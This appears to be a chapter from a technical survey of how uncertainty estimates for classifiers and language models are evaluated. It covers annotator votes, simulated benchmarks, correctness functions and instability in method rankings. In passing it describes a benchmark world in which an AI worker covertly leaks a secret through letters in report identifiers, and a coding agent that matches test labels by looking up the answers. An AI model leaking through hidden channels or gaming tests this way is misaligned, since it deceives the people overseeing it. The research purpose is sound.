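Repeated labels can also distinguish the two post offices from the earlier discussion of evidential networks. In the first, every smudge was equally likely to be a 7 or a 1, while in the second, each smudge was certainly one or the other. Two independent labels for the same smudge would agree half the time in the first office and always in the second. But two labels are too few to estimate the probability for each smudge. In the first office, a quarter of the smudges would get no 7s, half would get one and a quarter would get two, although the true probability of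 a 7 is 0.5 for all of them. Dai and colleagues use this case to show that a model can match the pattern of a few labels well and still misjudge how much the true probabilities vary.

Hofman and colleagues used annotators' votes to test conformal prediction on individual images. On MiceBone, the four methods they compared all had an average coverage of about 90%, but the prediction set contained at least 90% of an image's votes for only 74% to 79% of images, depending on the method. Noise in the votes may explain some of the failures, but the test addresses the patient's question about her own case. On CIFAR-10H, they also checked how often a range of probabilities contained the annotators' distribution, and found that higher coverage required wider ranges.

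These tests assume that the votes reflect the probability that matters. Peterson and colleagues have some evidence for this. Networks trained on the votes did better than networks trained on single labels when both were tested on other photographs with ordinary labels. Their accuracy was 84.5% rather than 83.5%, and their log loss was 0.5 rather than 0.7.

But annotators can share a mistake. In some countries, people write a 1 with a long upstroke, and 51 annotators from elsewhere might all read it as a 7. Their votes would then show no uncertainty, and the letter would go to the wrong town. Hofman and colleagues treat annotation as part of the process that generates the data and set aside the annotators' own uncertainty. That is reasonable if the machine should imitate annotators, but the post office needs to know which digit the sender meant.

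### Simulated worlds with known probabilities

Dai and colleagues avoid human judgment by inventing the process that produces the outcomes. Their benchmark has three simulated worlds, where a model predicts whether a journal will accept a paper, whether an AI worker has leaked a secret, or whether a company will default on its debts. In each world, a hidden state determines the outcome, and the model reads a short memo that reveals only part of that state. To get the exact probability of the outcome given a memo, they add up the probabilities of all hidden states that would produce the memo and calculate what share of that total comes from states that lead to the outcome.

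In the leak case, an AI worker gives each report a random 16-letter identifier. Half the time, it replaces one letter with a secret letter, in a position that depends on the type of report. Suppose we learn from the memo that the secret is one of the eight letters from a to h, and the identifier has a "b" in the relevant position. The chance of a "b" there was 1/8 if the worker leaked the secret and 1/26 if it didn't. The probability of a leak is therefore (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 0.765. If the letter there were outside a to h, the probability would be zero.

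The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probability p and the model's probability q:

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

KL divergence is the part of the expected log loss that a better model could avoid. For the smudged digit, it is zero for a prediction of 0.6 and 0.31 for a prediction of 0.9, so it does not give the misleading result that the single label gave.

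Dai and colleagues tested 16 models: eight generative language models and eight "decision models", which return a probability for a question directly. Each model received 25 example memos with their outcomes, then judged 900 new cases per world in three batches. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence for peer review, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Decision models did well for their price. Across the three worlds, there were 14 instances of a model for which no other model was both cheaper and more accurate, and ten of these were decision models. Dai and colleagues don't claim that the differences behind these rankings are statistically significant.

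A separate test varied the number of examples. In peer review, the divergence of a decision model called Jev fell from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50, while that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 0.199 to 0.411. Ignoring the memos and always giving the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would score about 0.36. Luna did worse than this on average with 50 examples, though its results varied considerably between batches.

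Another experiment shows that single labels can mislead. Dai and colleagues gave a coding agent the test answers and asked it to write a prediction program. One program for credit risk matched every label by looking up the answers. Measured against the true probabilities, its expected accuracy was 96.1%, below the 97.5% that the best possible predictor would achieve. It fell short because it gave the less probable answer wherever the label came from an unlikely outcome.

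Researchers who know the true probabilities can also test the scores themselves. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within many groups at once, such as theoretical papers and papers on narrow problems. The tester bins each group's predictions and weights each bin's gap by its share of all cases, much as for ECE, but reports only the largest weighted gap. The true probabilities have a multicalibration error of zero, but Dai and colleagues' estimates of that error from sampled outcomes in the peer review and credit worlds were positive at every sample size they tried.

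The cause is the same sampling noise that inflates ECE, and taking the largest gap increases its effect. The peer review world has 54 groups and ten bins, so the largest gap is chosen from up to 540. If one bin holds 100 of 1,000 cases, each with a true probability of 0.5, chance alone typically moves its weighted gap by 0.005. A positive value is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration unless the tester knows what a perfect model would score on the same number of cases. The estimates did approach the correct values as the samples grew, and the score still separated a reasonable model from one that always gave the base rate.

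The probabilities in *ProbabilityBench* are exact only for someone who knows the rules of each world. The models saw a few examples, too few for even an ideal learner to work out all the rules. A high divergence may therefore mean that a model reasoned badly or that it had too little evidence. The benchmark gives the correct aleatoric uncertainty, but it doesn't show how unsure a model should have been about the rules after 25 examples. Its rules are invented and its memos follow fixed templates, so a model that does well on them may not do well on real loan applications.

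### Outcomes after deployment

The post office could instead wait to see which letters go astray. These outcomes come from the letters the machine handles, so nobody has to assume that a test set resembles them. Each letter still has only one outcome, but that is enough for average scores such as log loss and for the error-detection AUROC, which Pignet and colleagues showed is highest when cases are ranked by their true risk of error.

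Comparing these averages assumes that the post office learns about an unbiased sample of outcomes. Suppose the machine sorts 1,000 letters at an average confidence of 0.95 and misroutes 80, but people return only half of the misrouted letters. The machine's accuracy is 92%, but the office records 96%, so an overconfident machine appears slightly underconfident. The office does learn the right digit for every doubtful letter, because a clerk checks them all. To correct the imbalance, it would also have to check a random sample of the letters that the machine sorted with high confidence.

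Outcomes can also show whether uncertainty changes sensibly over time. In an illustration by Hofman and colleagues, a model predicted each case in a data stream before learning its outcome. After an abrupt change in the inputs, its epistemic uncertainty rose briefly and then fell as it learned, while its aleatoric uncertainty stayed high because the new cases were noisier. This pattern fits the definitions, but it doesn't show that either estimate was the right size.

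### Should a digit reader be unsure about a B?

In one published test, an evidential network trained on handwritten digits was far more uncertain about letters than other methods were. Steiner doubts that this is correct. The letter B looks like an 8 but certainly not like a 2, so giving all ten digits the same probability ignores evidence.

If the mark must be a digit, leaning towards 8 is reasonable, because a carelessly written 8 could easily have this shape and a 2 hardly could. If the digit is an 8, a forecast of 10% for every digit has a log loss of 2.3, compared with 0.1 for a forecast that gives 8 a 90% chance.

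The case for being unsure is that the mark may not be a digit. Suppose one mark in ten is an 8, and one 8 in 1,000 looks like a B. If one mark in 1,000 is a real letter B, a mark that looks like a B has about a 91% chance of being the letter. If only one in a million is, the same mark has a 99% chance of being an 8. The answer depends on an assumption about what people write in postcode boxes, and a training set of digits contains no information about that.

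An evidential network could be consistent with both arguments by giving 8 the highest average probability while keeping its parameters small, which indicates little relevant evidence. How small they should be depends on how much epistemic uncertainty the network ought to have, and researchers' definitions of epistemic uncertainty give different answers.

If half the models in an ensemble predict with probability 1 that the mark is an 8 and the other half predict with probability 1 that it is a 3, the entropy formula gives 0.69, its maximum for two classes. If instead every probability of an 8 between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the formula gives only 0.19. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, contrasts such measures of disagreement with a set of axioms that assign the most epistemic uncertainty to the second case, because no probability has been ruled out.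 Methods that measure how much training data lies near an input give neither extreme, and their results depend on a prior.

Defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) gives one precise version, the fall in a prediction's entropy after training on unlimited new data, and distinguishes it from other quantities that researchers have confused with it. For the B, how far the entropy falls depends on what the new data contains. From unlimited digits, the network would learn that a digit with this shape is nearly always an 8, but from unlimited post, with letters labelled as letters, it might learn that the mark isn't a digit.

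Once someone fixes these assumptions, epistemic uncertainty can have a correct value. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and generated artificial outcomes from known distributions over functions, so they could work out which functions remained plausible after training and how plausible each was. They define epistemic uncertainty as the expected extra error of a model's prediction across those functions.

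An example with parcels shows how this definition differs from others. Suppose the data make 1 kg and 3 kg equally plausible as the average weight of a type of parcel, and every network in an ensemble predicts 3 kg. The ensemble's spread is zero. If the true average is 3 kg, its excess squared error is also zero. The variance of the two plausible averages is 1. The expected excess squared error is ½ × (3 − 1)² + ½ × 0 = 2, which is that variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the 2 kg midpoint. These four values correctly measure different quantities, each of which corresponds to something researchers have called epistemic uncertainty.

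Among the 17 methods that Wizgall and colleagues tested, two based on Gaussian processes (distributions over smooth functions) came closest to the reference values. Most methods tracked the variance of the plausible functions better than the full expected error, so they missed errors caused by the model's own bias. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar finding from an experiment that retrained models on many datasets drawn from one known process. The methods captured part of the variation between the trained models but none of their bias.

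Better data could settle some of the dispute. The post office can count how many marks in postcode boxes are letters, and simulations can show which methods best estimate a defined quantity. But data cannot settle whether "epistemic uncertainty" should mean disagreement, the range of what remains plausible or expected extra error. Steiner hopes that methods disagree about the B because they have "different background assumptions". If that is the reason, a user could choose the assumptions that fit the job, but each paper would have to state its assumptions and the quantity it estimates.

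## Language models, where correctness itself must be judged

Counting a digit classifier's mistakes takes no judgment, because each answer either matches the label or doesn't. A language model can word the same correct answer in many ways, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Someone therefore has to decide which answers are wrong before a tester can check whether the model was more uncertain about them.

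### Reading uncertainty from text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of an answer is a product:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × …

A low probability for an answer can signal uncertainty, but the probability also tends to fall as the answer gets longer. A ten-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.95 has a total probability of about 0.60, the same as a one-token answer with a probability of 0.60. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the log probabilities over the tokens, so the ten-token answer counts as more certain.

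Another approach is to ask the same question several times, let the model choose its tokens at random according to their probabilities, and measure how much the answers disagree. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, compares meanings instead of wordings. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times. It writes "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once and "Sydney" three times. A separate model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. This gives one group with 70% of the answers and one with 30%, and the entropy of those shares is 0.61. Treating the four wordings as four different answers would give 1.28. (The original method weights answers by their probabilities, while this simpler version counts them.)

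Graph-based methods replace the groups with a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of answers. One of them, EigV, calculates an effective number of meanings from all the similarities. If every similarity is 0 or 1, the result is the number of groups. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.33 meanings.

A tester can also prompt the model for its confidence as a percentage. Another option is to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and measure the probability it assigns to the word "True". Researchers call this probability P(True).

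### Who marks the answers?

In the usual evaluation, a model answers a set of questions, a correctness function labels each answer right or wrong, and the tester computes the AUROC between uncertainty and error. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 earlier works, of which eleven used question answering and only two relied on people to judge the output. Most methods score the same answers from the same model, which avoids the problem that ensembles caused by changing the classifier, but the correctness labels introduce a new problem.

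Many papers use ROUGE-L to label answers as correct or incorrect. It finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Precision is the fraction of the answer's words that are in this sequence, recall is the fraction of the reference's words that are in it, and the F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 score is 0.29. A tester who accepts scores of at least 0.3 would mark this correct answer wrong.

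The same rule can accept a wrong answer. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) uses this threshold and reports that one model repeatedly named Walter Matthau's first film as "The Gangster" instead of "The Kentuckian". The two-word titles share the word "The", so the F1 score is 0.5 and the answer passes unless the tester removes articles first.

Other correctness functions compare numerical representations of the two texts or use a second language model as a judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the word-matching functions disagreed substantially with the judges, and that the choice of function changed the ranking of uncertainty methods. They then picked the most favorable correctness function for each method and counted how often the method ranked in the top three across their question-answering tests. The reference column averages the results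 from several judges.

| Uncertainty estimate | In top three, reference | In top three, most favorable function |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56% | 67% |
| Probability of the top answer | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Least probable token | 13% | 50% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |

With a favorable function, answer length alone reached the top three as often as the best method in the reference column. Thirteen of the 14 estimates tested improved. The table shows how much freedom a researcher has without changing the uncertainty method. It doesn't show that anyone has cheated, because some improvement is inevitable when a researcher can pick the best of many results.

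### Errors that favor one method

Mislabelled answers do less harm if the mistakes are random. If a correctness function flips each label with probability p, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that, given enough data,

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With 10% of labels flipped, AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. The gap shrinks but the order survives. (The formula is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common, and otherwise the gap shrinks further.)

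Mistakes in judging correctness can reverse the order when they depend on the answer. Suppose a model gives ten answers, of which four are short and right (R), two are long and right (L), and four are short and wrong (W). ROUGE-L marks both long answers wrong, as it did with Canberra.

| Method | Answers, most certain first | AUROC with L marked right | AUROC with L marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
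| Semantic entropy | R R L L R W R W W W | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Answer probability | R R R R W W W W L L | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Changing the correctness labels of two answers gives the worse method a perfect score. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, which makes them look more uncertain, and lower ROUGE-L scores, which makes them more likely to be marked wrong. This shared dependence on length raises the AUROC when answer probability is used to measure uncertainty and ROUGE-L to judge correctness.

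*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that any bias shared by the uncertainty estimate and the correctness function distorts AUROC in this way, and it reports finding the length bias in practice. The paper compares eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets, using seven correctness functions. Answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty methods when the correctness function matched words or text representations, but it came last when language models judged correctness.

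To test which correctness functions are reliable, researchers had four people label each of 450 answers. Language-model judges matched the human labels most closely. ROUGE-L recall, which ignores extra words, came next, but a model can score well on it by listing several wrong answers alongside the right one.

Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges, provided that testers compare the judges' ratings with people's on each new task. A judge could share a bias with the method it is grading, especially if the same language model does both jobs. Their evidence also comes from questions with short, definite answers, which are the easiest to judge.

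Ielanskyi and colleagues propose averaging the AUROCs from several judges with different instructions. In their tests, four judges roughly halved the variation seen with one, and using more than about ten added little. The researchers also recommend tasks that a program can check exactly, because averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share. For example, unit tests can check generated code, and a short script can verify that a text meets stated constraints, such as a required word count.

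Such tasks also show the limits of judges. Many different texts can satisfy the same constraints, and on one set of these problems, only the largest judges, with specially adapted instructions, ranked uncertainty methods much as the exact check did. Ielanskyi and colleagues add two tests that don't require marking answers. One checks whether uncertainty is higher for unanswerable questions, and the other checks whether it rises as a tester shuffles more of the words in a passage. However, both measure something other than mistakes, much as out-of-distribution tests do for images.

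### Questions with several right answers

Even a perfect judge needs a question with a definite answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) studies questions with several right answers, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", where heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence between a true distribution over answers and the model's distribution.

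If there is only one right answer, this divergence is −log p(right answer). Disagreement among sampled answers is then informative, because if no answer has a probability above 0.5, neither does the right one, and the divergence is at least −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69.

That connection no longer holds when a question has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution for the fire triangle from how often each fact appears in Wikipedia, which gave 35% heat, 36% fuel and 29% oxygen. A model with these probabilities has an entropy of 1.1, close to the maximum, but zero divergence from the estimated distribution. A model that gives heat 98% and the others 1% each has an entropy of 0.11 and a divergence of 1.9. They also prove that no formula using only the model's probabilities can determine whether a spread of answers comes from the model's ignorance or from the question having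 several right answers.

The test used six language models. The score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimate also has the higher divergence, so random estimates would score 0.5.

| Estimate | TriviaQA, treated as having one right answer | MAQA*, several answers | AmbigQA*, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
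| Disagreement among three language models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear classifier on the model's internal state | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The results are strong evidence that these scores don't measure this divergence on ambiguous questions. Whether that is a failure depends on what the user wants. "Heat" is always a good answer for someone who asks for one component of the fire triangle, so a model that always gives it makes no mistakes despite its large divergence. The probabilities matter more when they describe real frequencies or when the user needs the full range of answers.

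The true distribution is also an assumption. Tomov and colleagues got similar distributions from other text collections, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies with unlimited data. Dai and colleagues avoid that assumption by inventing worlds with known probabilities.

An earlier test, *MAQA* (2024), instead asked models to give all the valid answers and measured how well uncertainty detected errors. Performance fell much more on questions with several valid answers than on questions with ambiguous wording, which models often treated as having only one answer. Datasets don't divide cleanly into ambiguous and unambiguous ones either. Taparia and colleagues took their question about Matthau from TriviaQA, and point out that "first movie" could mean his first credited role or his earliest appearance on screen.

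### The clustering argument

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, make a more general objection. Their argument has four steps:

1. The main methods sort a model's answers or beliefs into groups and measure how concentrated they are.
2. Such grouping can measure consistency but not truth.
3. Language models make some mistakes consistently.
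4. The usual evaluations hide those mistakes, because easy cases dominate the AUROC and the correctness labels are unreliable.

They conclude that these methods give a false sense of safety, and that uncertainty estimates need to be tied to external facts.

The claim about grouping is literally true of semantic entropy and nearly true of the graph-based methods, since EigV uses the same mathematics as a standard clustering algorithm. It fits P(True) poorly, because that method uses a single probability about a single answer. Chen and colleagues concede that P(True) works differently. Their evidence is a plot in which a model's internal states separate by high and low P(True), but any estimate that a network computes from its internal states could produce such a plot.

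Chen and colleagues' own figures also suggest that the methods aren't interchangeable. Of the 10% of questions that each method scored as most uncertain, semantic entropy and EigV shared about 24%, while semantic entropy and P(True) shared about 15%. Chance alone would give 10%. Chen and colleagues present this low overlap as a sign of instability, but it is equally a sign that "clustering" covers several different measurements.

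The distinction between consistency and truth is sound, and their conference slides show why it matters. A model that answers "Sydney" every time and one that answers "Canberra" every time both have a semantic entropy of zero, so no threshold on semantic entropy can separate them.

Chen and colleagues argue that users need to detect errors, and that researchers already accept this goal when they compute AUROC against correctness. Their argument is convincing for anyone who wants a safeguard. The opposing view is that uncertainty should describe what a model believes, so a model that firmly believes the answer is Sydney should report high confidence.

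The best reply comes from theorems by Tomov and colleagues, which show why consistency can be good evidence of truth without being the same as truth. Suppose each question has one right answer, and the model's average log loss is 0.3. Whenever the model gives a wrong answer at least 95% probability, the right one gets at most 5%, so the log loss on that question is at least 3.0. The model can therefore make such confident mistakes on at most 10% of all questions. If it is this confident on half the questions, at least 80% of those answers are right.

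This reply shows that grouping answers can provide information about correctness, but semantic entropy is still not a sufficient safeguard on its own. The guarantee holds on average over questions like those in the test. On a subject the model has learned badly, its log loss may be too high for the bound to be informative, and even a 20% error rate among confident answers would be unacceptable for drug doses.

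Chen and colleagues set too strict a standard when they say that a system is unsafe if it approves a single high-risk falsehood. No known method meets that standard, and imperfect warnings can still help a human checker find many of the errors.

Some of their remedies are useful even to readers who reject the clustering label. They want testers to allow false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers and report the share of errors caught. This focuses the test on the cases that matter, but it requires a large dataset, since even one false alarm in 1,000 right answers would break the limit. They also want methods shown to work first on code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

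Their proposal to average performance over all sampling temperatures is less persuasive. At a temperature of zero, a model gives the same answer every time, so methods that measure disagreement between samples must fail. But a developer can often draw the extra samples at a higher temperature than the one used for the answer shown to the user.

### The comparisons of 2026

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the same uncertainty estimate can detect errors well in one model and worse than chance in another. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, using the answer's probability to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.87 for one model, 0.68 for another and 0.33 for a third. An AUROC of 0.33 means that the third model tended to be more certain when it was wrong.

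They correct the scores by training a small network on labelled answers to turn each raw score into a probability of being right. For the third model, this raised the AUROC to 0.69. Reversing the original ranking would have given 0.67, so most of the gain came from learning whether a higher score meant an answer was more or less likely to be right. This supports the call for external labels, but labels can't make a single score distinguish two answers to which it gives the same value, such as a consistent "Sydney" and a consistent "Canberra".

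Results for the consistency methods themselves differ between studies. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, arithmetic and code, and found that two graph-based methods, EigV and Deg, performed best overall. Deg measures how similar the sampled answers are to one another. Yet for the three models above, Srey and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.55 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, where Tomov and colleagues had reported 0.73 to 0.91. Srey's and Tomov's studies used different models and targets, so neither result refutes the other, but a reader of only one would judge semantic entropy very differently from a reader of only the other.

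Ou and colleagues also found that results depend on the task and on whether a model reasons before answering. Taparia and colleagues saw a similar dependence. For one model, disagreement among sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.64 on trivia and 0.38 on school arithmetic. They used ROUGE-L to judge correctness on both tasks, even though a program could check the final numbers in arithmetic exactly, so poor labels may explain part of the drop.

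Despite the warnings of 2025, researchers still have no settled way to judge correctness. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that papers often do not state their definition of correctness, and that researchers compare results obtained with different correctness functions. Researchers also disagree about what earlier work did. Santilli and colleagues say that the paper that introduced semantic entropy used a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5, while Chen and colleagues say it used 0.3.

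Researchers studying language models still have the older disagreements about what epistemic uncertainty means, which task to test and which score to use. They also disagree about how to label answers as correct, whereas image researchers could mostly take their labels from the dataset. Exact checks settle the labeling dispute for code and arithmetic, but not the older disagreements. When Ielanskyi and colleagues used exact checks, the uncertainty methods that did best on code still differed from those that did best on constrained writing.

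## When a published ranking of methods can be relied on

A ranking of uncertainty methods is reliable if it stays the same under changes that shouldn't affect which method is better. The order should hold when every method gets equal tuning and computation. It should also hold on other datasets, with a new sample of training examples, and with new random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices in training such as a network's starting weights.

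The claim that deep ensembles give the best uncertainty estimates is a good test case because many researchers accept it and several large comparisons provide evidence about it.

### The comparison behind the claim

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how distribution shift affects uncertainty estimates. They compared ensembles of ten networks with a plain network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also used newsgroup posts, 37 million records of online advertisements and a genomics dataset.

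Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the shift grew. On slightly distorted photographs the methods had similarly low ECEs, but on heavily distorted ones the ensembles had the lowest. Temperature scaling did worse there because a temperature chosen on clean photographs may not suit distorted ones. Ensembles also did best on the newsgroup and genomics data and in most of the advertising tests.

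There were two exceptions. Variational inference beat the ensemble on handwritten digits that the researchers had rotated or moved sideways. It had the best Brier score under strong shift, although it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. On the advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once the researchers replaced more than 60% of the categories with random ones to simulate shift.

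Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods on digits doesn't reflect their ranking on other datasets. Digits should therefore get little weight in a general ranking, but results on them are still relevant to the post office, whose machine reads digits.

### Equal tuning

Ovadia and colleagues searched automatically for good training settings for each method on every dataset except ImageNet, but they applied temperature scaling only to the plain network. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) argues that log losses are comparable only when every method, including an ensemble, uses its best temperature.

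Suppose two models each read 89% of characters correctly. Model A distinguishes clear characters from smudged ones. It reads the clear half with 98% accuracy and the smudged half with 80%, but reports confidences of 99.96% and 94.1%. Model B can't distinguish the two halves and reports 89% confidence for every character. If we score each reading as right or wrong, A's expected log loss is 0.386 and B's is 0.347, so B ranks higher. Applying a temperature of 2 lowers A's confidences to 98% and 80%, matching its accuracies, and reduces its log loss to 0.299. B's best temperature is 1, so its log loss doesn't change and A now ranks higher.

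Ashukha and colleagues found that temperature scaling can reverse a ranking on ImageNet. Test-time augmentation, which gives each network a randomly cropped or flipped copy of the photograph, made deep ensembles more accurate but worsened their log loss. After temperature scaling, the ensembles with augmentation had a better log loss than those without. Temperature scaling also reduced the apparent advantage of several Bayesian methods. On three types of network, a plain network usually matched dropout and variational inference once each method used its best temperature.

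Choosing a temperature on the same data used for the final score would make every method look better than it is. Ashukha and colleagues therefore split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on each half, and compute the score on the other. They repeat this five times and average the results.

Their recalibrated score still depends heavily on accuracy, with a correlation above 0.95 in their experiments. It also applies only to data like the training data.

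### Equal computation

*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that computation and memory grow in proportion to the number of networks in an ensemble. The benefits grow more slowly. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles of up to 50 networks kept improving on CIFAR-10, but five networks gave most of the gain.

Ashukha and colleagues compare methods on one scale by calculating each method's deep ensemble equivalent, which is the number of separately trained networks an ensemble would need to reach the same recalibrated log loss. Suppose an ensemble of two networks has a loss of 0.74, an ensemble of three has a loss of 0.70, and dropout with 50 passes through one network has a loss of 0.72. Dropout's deep ensemble equivalent is then 2.5, because 0.72 is halfway between the two ensemble losses.

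On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, many methods averaged dozens of predictions but performed only about as well as a handful of separately trained networks averaged together. Dropout and variational inference were among the weakest. Snapshot ensembles, which save copies of a network at widely separated points in one long training run, came closer to matching ensembles of separately trained networks.

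These comparisons give each method the same number of passes at prediction time. That suits a post office that trains its machine once and then reads millions of letters, but it leaves out the computation needed for training, which is much greater for an ensemble than for dropout.

Equal tuning matters here too. With one type of network on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of about 70 snapshots performed as well as a deep ensemble of 100 separately trained networks. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the separately trained networks needed longer training or a different learning rate. If so, the snapshots were compared with a poorly tuned ensemble.

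A developer can also use the extra computation on a single network. On ImageNet, one network that averaged its predictions over altered copies of each photograph came close to a plain deep ensemble with the same number of passes, and it needed no extra training. The same averaging improved the ensemble too, so the single network came close only to the ensemble without it.

Another option is a larger network. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters, or pattern detectors, in each layer and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium to strong distortion. But this makes a network only about four times as large, while their ensemble had ten networks. Ensembles may therefore have performed better partly because they used more computation.

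Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) reached a less favorable conclusion about ensembles in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* Using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained by other researchers, they argue that a single larger network can match an ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and performance under distribution shift. If they are right, an ensemble is a convenient way to improve accuracy, its better uncertainty estimates come with that accuracy, and disagreement among its members matters less than researchers often assume.

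### Other datasets

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested the claim on WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as a change of cameras in wildlife photography. It used several types of network and a signed calibration error, which distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence.

Combining several networks again generally helped, even when each network was itself a Bayesian approximation, so an ordinary deep ensemble isn't necessarily the best kind. Seligmann and colleagues also found that ensembles could fail when built from large pretrained language models adapted to new tasks. A plausible reason is that all the members start from the same pretrained weights and so make similar mistakes.

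### New training samples

Researchers usually train every method on one fixed training set, so their results don't show whether another sample would have changed the winner. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six methods on five regression datasets, one of them artificial. The methods were a plain network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble, conformal prediction and two other Bayesian approximations.

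At each of several training sizes between 30 and 500 examples, 50 random samples were drawn. Every method was trained from scratch on each sample and scored on a fixed test set. The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better.

They then fitted a statistical model to the 50 scores for each method. In this model, each score is the sum of the method's true average, an effect of the particular sample, which is the same for all methods, and random variation whose size can differ between methods. The model gives the probability that one method's true average is better than another's. The table shows the probability that dropout beats the deep ensemble.

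| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy (buildings) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete (strength) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht (hull resistance) | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the Energy data, the probability that dropout beats the ensemble is 1.000 at 50 examples and 0.019 at 200. A researcher who tested only at 50 would recommend dropout, and one who tested only at 200 would recommend the ensemble, each with strong evidence at the size they chose. The ranking also depends on the dataset, since dropout led at every size on Kin8nm and the ensemble did on Yacht. On Concrete, neither was clearly better at 200 examples, and another Bayesian approximation had a better average score than both from 100 examples up.

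These results don't contradict the earlier image studies, which used far more data and much larger networks. Zhan and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each and acknowledge that their findings may not extend to classification or larger networks.

Their comparison also did not meet the condition of equal tuning. They used fixed training settings at every size, and many of the resulting networks were badly overconfident. On the artificial data with 50 examples, the plain network's 90% intervals contained almost none of the true outcomes, while the ensemble's contained 58% and dropout's 69%. Recalibration might have changed the ranking, but it would have required setting aside some of the 50 examples.

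The probabilities for Energy may also be too close to 0 and 1. Only 538 examples were available for training, so two random samples of 200 shared about 74 on average, and all 50 runs used the same test set. The results would probably vary more if each run used new data.

### What one experiment can detect

A method can be better on average and still lose in a single experiment. Zhan and colleagues therefore calculate a minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that a new experiment would show in the right direction with a chosen probability:

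minimum detectable difference = z × σ

σ² = V + σ_A² + σ_B²

Here V is the remaining uncertainty about the average difference between methods A and B, expressed as a variance. σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of each method's score between runs, so σ is the standard deviation of the difference that a new experiment would find. For a probability of 80%, z is 0.84. (The paper's appendix gives 1.28, which is the value for 90%, but the reported results fit 0.84.)

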